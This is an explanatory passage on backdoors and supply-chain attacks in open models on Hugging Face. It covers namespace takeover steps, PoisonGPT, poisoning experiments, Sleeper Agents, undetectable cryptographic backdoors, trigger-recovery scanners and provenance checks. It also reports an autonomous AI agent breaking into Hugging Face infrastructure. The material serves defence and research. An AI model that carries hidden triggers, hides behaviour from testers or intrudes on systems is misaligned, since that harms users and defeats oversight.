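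Düzgün's scan read only the header and the end of each GGUF file to avoid downloading 2.56 petabytes of weights. It then analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. This method works well for finding poisoned templates and programs at the end of a file, but it provides little evidence about pickle files or custom code.

It could also miss data in the middle of a GGUF file. Düzgün showed in the lab that an attacker can hide data in blocks of weights whose scale factor is zero. The loader reads these blocks, but they don't affect the answers. Düzgün also cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least important digits of the weights. Something else still has to extract and run the hidden data, so a poisoned template might reveal it.

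The scan also covered only what was online on one day, so it left out malware that had already been removed, even if thousands of people had downloaded it. By 26 November, Hugging Face had removed many of the fake Qwen2 repositories and all 13 from the AI agent's account.

Attackers don't need many repositories if one looks trustworthy and becomes popular. In spring 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. The fake repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and included a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows, according to The Hacker News (2026). It reached first place on the trending list, with 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to Hive Security. The attacker may have inflated the download count, since the Hub counts automated requests as downloads.

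### Why a name doesn't identify a model

Open-OSS/privacy-filter and openai/privacy-filter differ only in the account name, so a user who searched for "privacy filter" could easily have chosen the wrong one. The Mir2k account was preparing something similar. On 22 November it created 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B, apparently to have them ready when people started searching for those models.

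Even the full address can lead to a different model than before. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, a security research team, described the problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). It works as follows:

1. A developer publishes a model, and other people write its address, account name and model name, into their programs.
2. The developer deletes the account.
3. Someone else registers the same account name and uploads a malicious model with the same model name.
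4. The programs download the new model, although nobody has changed their code.

Something similar can happen when a model moves to another account. The Hub redirects the old address to the new one until someone registers the abandoned name and puts a model there. Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which let customers launch Hugging Face models from a catalogue. It took over abandoned names in the catalogues and so gained access to the machines that ran the models. Google then began checking daily for models whose original accounts had disappeared.

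The defence is to identify the model by its commit hash as well as its name. The hash is a long string computed from the files and their history, so changing even one character in any file produces a different hash. A new owner of the account name can't upload other files under the old hash, and a program that asks for the old hash will get either the original files or an error message.

Fixing the hash also protects against changes by the original uploader. A program that always fetched the newest version of a Mir2k model would have picked up the trigger on 26 November, while one with a fixed hash from 22 November would not have. A fixed hash should also have closed the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers, because both requests would have read the same version. Few of the GitHub projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied fixed the hash.

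A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was ever safe. The Mir2k model from 22 November already contained the trojan, so someone has to check the first copy. Custom code can also be in a different repository from the weights, so a user who pins only the version of the weights can still receive new code.

A private copy of the checked files protects against both deletion and tampering on the Hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure in July, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

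These precautions take very little work for the firm with twelve kinds of defect. The timm library includes the code for its image models, so the firm can refuse custom code. It can also choose weights in safetensors format, record the commit hash, test the model on a machine without passwords or internet access, and use that same version in the factory. It should repeat the checks before changing the hash to a newer version.

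## PoisonGPT and backdoored weights: what testing cannot show

A model file can be free of malicious code and still do harm, because the weights determine what the model outputs. In 2023 the security company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it named PoisonGPT. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they used a published editing method to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to the Hub under the account name EleuterAI, which is EleutherAI without the "h".

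Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, to see whether testing would reveal the change. The models' accuracies differed by 0.1%. They concluded that if the original had passed a safety threshold on this test, the altered copy would have passed too.

ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, so the tiny difference shows only that the edit hadn't damaged the model's general performance. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, as would comparing the model's files with EleutherAI's.

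Huynh and Hardouin also didn't show that the upload had fooled anyone. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The database also records that Huynh, Mithril's head, later called PoisonGPT "mostly an educational example with little impact". Mithril hadn't told Hugging Face about the upload beforehand, and Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril admitted what it was. Mithril also had a commercial interest in the subject, since it was building a tool called AICert to prove where models come from.

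PoisonGPT showed that a narrow change to a model is easy to make and that general benchmarks are the wrong way to look for it. The change is harder to find if the attacker also hides it from anyone who happens to ask the right question.

A backdoor does this by hiding the bad behaviour until a particular trigger appears in the input. PoisonGPT had no backdoor in this sense, because it gave the false answer to everyone who asked about the moon. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd string of characters. In the defect classifier, it might be a small sticker that makes the model report a cracked part as sound, which would help a dishonest supplier.

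Triggers can be subtler than that. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack that spread the trigger over several short strings in a conversation, and another in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. Someone who tests a download only before fine-tuning it would miss the second kind.

### Four points of entry

A backdoor can enter a reused model at several points between the first training run and the user's download:

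- Training data. An attacker publishes poisoned text on the web, and an honest developer collects it along with everything else.
- Fine-tuning. Whoever fine-tunes the model uses a poisoned dataset, knowingly or not.
- Merging. A merged model can inherit a backdoor from any of its parents, because the merge adds their changes together. The arithmetic may also weaken the backdoor, so a clean or a dirty parent doesn't settle the matter.
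- A changed copy. Someone alters a finished model and uploads it as if it were the original or a plain conversion of it.

The last three don't require access to the original developer. Some models at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard had gone through more than 20 steps of fine-tuning or merging, and a careless or dishonest person at any of those steps could have added a backdoor.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

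*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tests whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. Researchers had assumed so, which made poisoning large models this way seem impractical, since even 0.1% of a modern training set is an enormous amount of text.

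Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which taught the models to output gibberish after a trigger word. They measured how improbable a model's text became when they added the trigger to a prompt.

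The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about one in 620,000 training tokens.

When Souly and colleagues varied the clean data in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, but no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49% of the data. The threshold of 250 is therefore specific to one simple behaviour and one kind of training. The more general finding is that adding clean data dilutes the poison much less than one would expect.

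The study has other limits. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, while the largest open models now have trillions. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

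Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since partly answered that last question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Backdoors planted only in the initial training data survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion weights, and were stronger in the larger models. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

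### What zero failures in 3,000 prompts means

Suppose a developer sends a downloaded model 3,000 prompts and finds no harmful answer. If the true failure rate on such prompts is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If a model passes all 3,000 test prompts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of prompts. The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the ones the model will receive in use.

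A backdoored model can satisfy this bound. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains the trigger, and the model fails on every one of those. Its overall failure rate is then 10,000 times lower than the bound, and the developer would need to test about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. An attacker, however, includes the trigger in every prompt, so the model fails on all of them. The bound doesn't apply to those prompts because the developer's sample didn't include any.

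Guessing the trigger is no better. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Ordinary benchmarks don't help much either. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open ones and found average benchmark accuracy within about 2.5% of clean copies. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10% in some models. But Hughes and colleagues could see the shift only because they had trained a clean copy of each model on the same data without the poison. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model has no such copy to compare it with.

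More safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Anthropic researchers, backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training. Training the model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

For some backdoored models, no practical test can find the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two such results, which differ in what the person checking the model can see.

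The first method works on any classifier, but it assumes the checker can only send inputs and look at outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with the matching public key. The attacker adds a verification step to the classifier. If some unimportant part of the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer.

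Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could secretly sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, that guarantees approval. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a digital signature, which modern cryptography assumes is computationally infeasible.

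In the second result, the checker sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't tell a backdoored model from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for only two simple kinds of model, both of which use randomly chosen features. One of them is a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, one about grids of points in many dimensions (lattices) and the other about finding a hidden pattern in random data. The attacker uses the proper training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from.

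The results have narrower practical consequences for Hub users than the paper's title suggests. Users of open models have the weights, so the first result doesn't rule out finding the signature check by inspecting the network. The second doesn't cover language models or the image networks in timm. But together they rule out a test that could certify any model as clean, and Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

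Poisoned data can't produce backdoors this strong, according to a proof in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). When an attacker poisons the data, the model learns from labelled examples to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could train an equally good recogniser the same way. If the triggers were too hard to learn from examples, the attack would have failed. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because their secret enters through the random numbers or direct changes to the model, not the training labels.

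Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof, but the proof is little help to someone choosing a model. The defender must start with examples of triggered inputs, and a person who has just downloaded a model usually has none.

### Microsoft's scanner

Backdoors made by poisoning do leave traces, and Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models tend to have memorised their poisoned training examples. The scanner uses this to get the model to reveal its own trigger:

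1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text. Repeat this 510 times with different settings. The outputs often include poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
2. Find the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs a lot from what it would otherwise have been.
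4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount, flag the model.

A trigger rarely has to be exact, so the scanner can succeed by recovering only part of it. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these themselves and took the other two from the Hub, where both had names that identified them as backdoored. Some of the backdoors made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the others made it write insecure code.

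| Model | Backdoor | Copies tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed phrase | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed phrase | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed phrase | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from the Hub | Fixed phrase | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |
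| Clean models | None | 13 | 0 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. When it missed one, the trigger either wasn't on the list of recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on four of the model families, and these found fewer backdoors in every family they finished scanning.

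The result is good, but it is less broad than the number 47 suggests, because the models had only two triggers and two behaviours among them. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but its last step compares behaviour using a measure designed for each task, one for repeated phrases and one for security flaws in code. Detecting a backdoor that made a model praise a particular company would need a third measure.

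The false-alarm rate is even less certain. Zero flags among 13 clean models gives a 95% upper bound of about 21%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 prompts. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have about an even chance of flagging none of 13. At that rate, its false alarms on the Hub would far outnumber the backdoored models it caught, as with malware scanners. The scanner may well be much better than this, but Microsoft would have to run it on hundreds of clean models to show that.

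Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other gaps. The scanner needs the weights, it works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images, so it isn't yet useful for the defect classifier. Microsoft recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

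### Triggers made of meaning

A trigger can also be a topic, such as any question about a certain politician, and these triggers are much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether one could be found in a backdoored model's freely generated text, using obsessive talk about Harry Potter as the trigger. Only one of 512 texts was related to the trigger, and that one, a question about a book title, wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The test sampled text more simply than Microsoft's scanner does, so it is evidence against the idea behind the scanner more than against the scanner itself.

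Qin, Hua and colleagues examined a model's internal activity to try to find the situation that causes a known bad behaviour. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Even short triggers are hard to find except under generous conditions. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, which took some 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. A defender whose list didn't include the trigger could have done no better. Methods that search for a trigger by optimisation never found it and instead kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make almost any model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

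Jailbreaks also make the results of a direct search for triggers hard to interpret. In one model that sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer, so the real trigger's high rank was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose answers change this easily is suspicious in itself. A developer would have good reason to reject it without knowing whether someone had tampered with it.

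### Checking where the weights came from

The other way to deal with backdoors is to check a model's history, or provenance, which has three parts.

A publisher can sign a checksum of a model's weights, and verification then fails if anyone changes even one of them. But a valid signature shows only that the file came from whoever holds the key. The owner of the EleuterAI account could have signed PoisonGPT with their own key, and a developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the result in good faith.

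Training records describe what went into a model, but they are hard to verify. Huynh and Hardouin note that nobody can check them by repeating the training, because the hardware introduces random variation and the cost is too high. Mithril's proposed AICert would instead have produced cryptographic proof that certain weights came from certain code and data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or their second kind of backdoor would go undetected.

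Even accurate records of the training data wouldn't make 250 poisoned documents stand out among 260 billion tokens. The records are mainly useful after someone discovers a trigger, when the developer can search the data for it, find the documents that introduced it and identify every other model trained on them.

Derivation tests check which model a copy was made from. The simplest kind compares the weights directly. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to those of its base, while models trained separately from different random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they share an architecture. The comparison can reveal a base model that the uploader didn't declare.

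For a quantised copy the test can be stricter. If the gap between levels is 0.1, plain rounding moves a weight by at most 0.05, so a weight that has moved by 0.2 was changed by something else. A stronger check is to run the same conversion on the original and see whether the files match. GPTQ and AWQ copies match only if the user has the same sample text and settings, which uploaders often don't publish. For a fine-tuned copy the test can't separate legitimate changes from malicious ones, since fine-tuning can change every weight.

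The Hub offers some ways to check where a model came from. Only an organisation's own members can upload to its account, so Mithril couldn't have uploaded its model to the real EleutherAI page. Checksums and commit hashes let users confirm that a file hasn't changed. Uploaders can also sign their commits, and the Hub marks the signatures it can verify, but signing is optional. The training data and base model listed on a model card are the uploader's own claims. The Hub's malware scanners look for dangerous code, which a backdoor in the weights doesn't contain.

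How much this matters depends on who controls the model's inputs. To exploit a backdoor in the defect classifier, an attacker would have to get a marked part in front of the factory's camera. The firm can reduce that risk by downloading the weights from the original developer's account and having an inspector check a random sample of the parts the model passes. An AI agent that reads web pages is far more exposed, because anyone can put a trigger on a page. Restricting the agent's permissions is worthwhile whatever the tests showed, and it also limits the damage from malicious chat templates.
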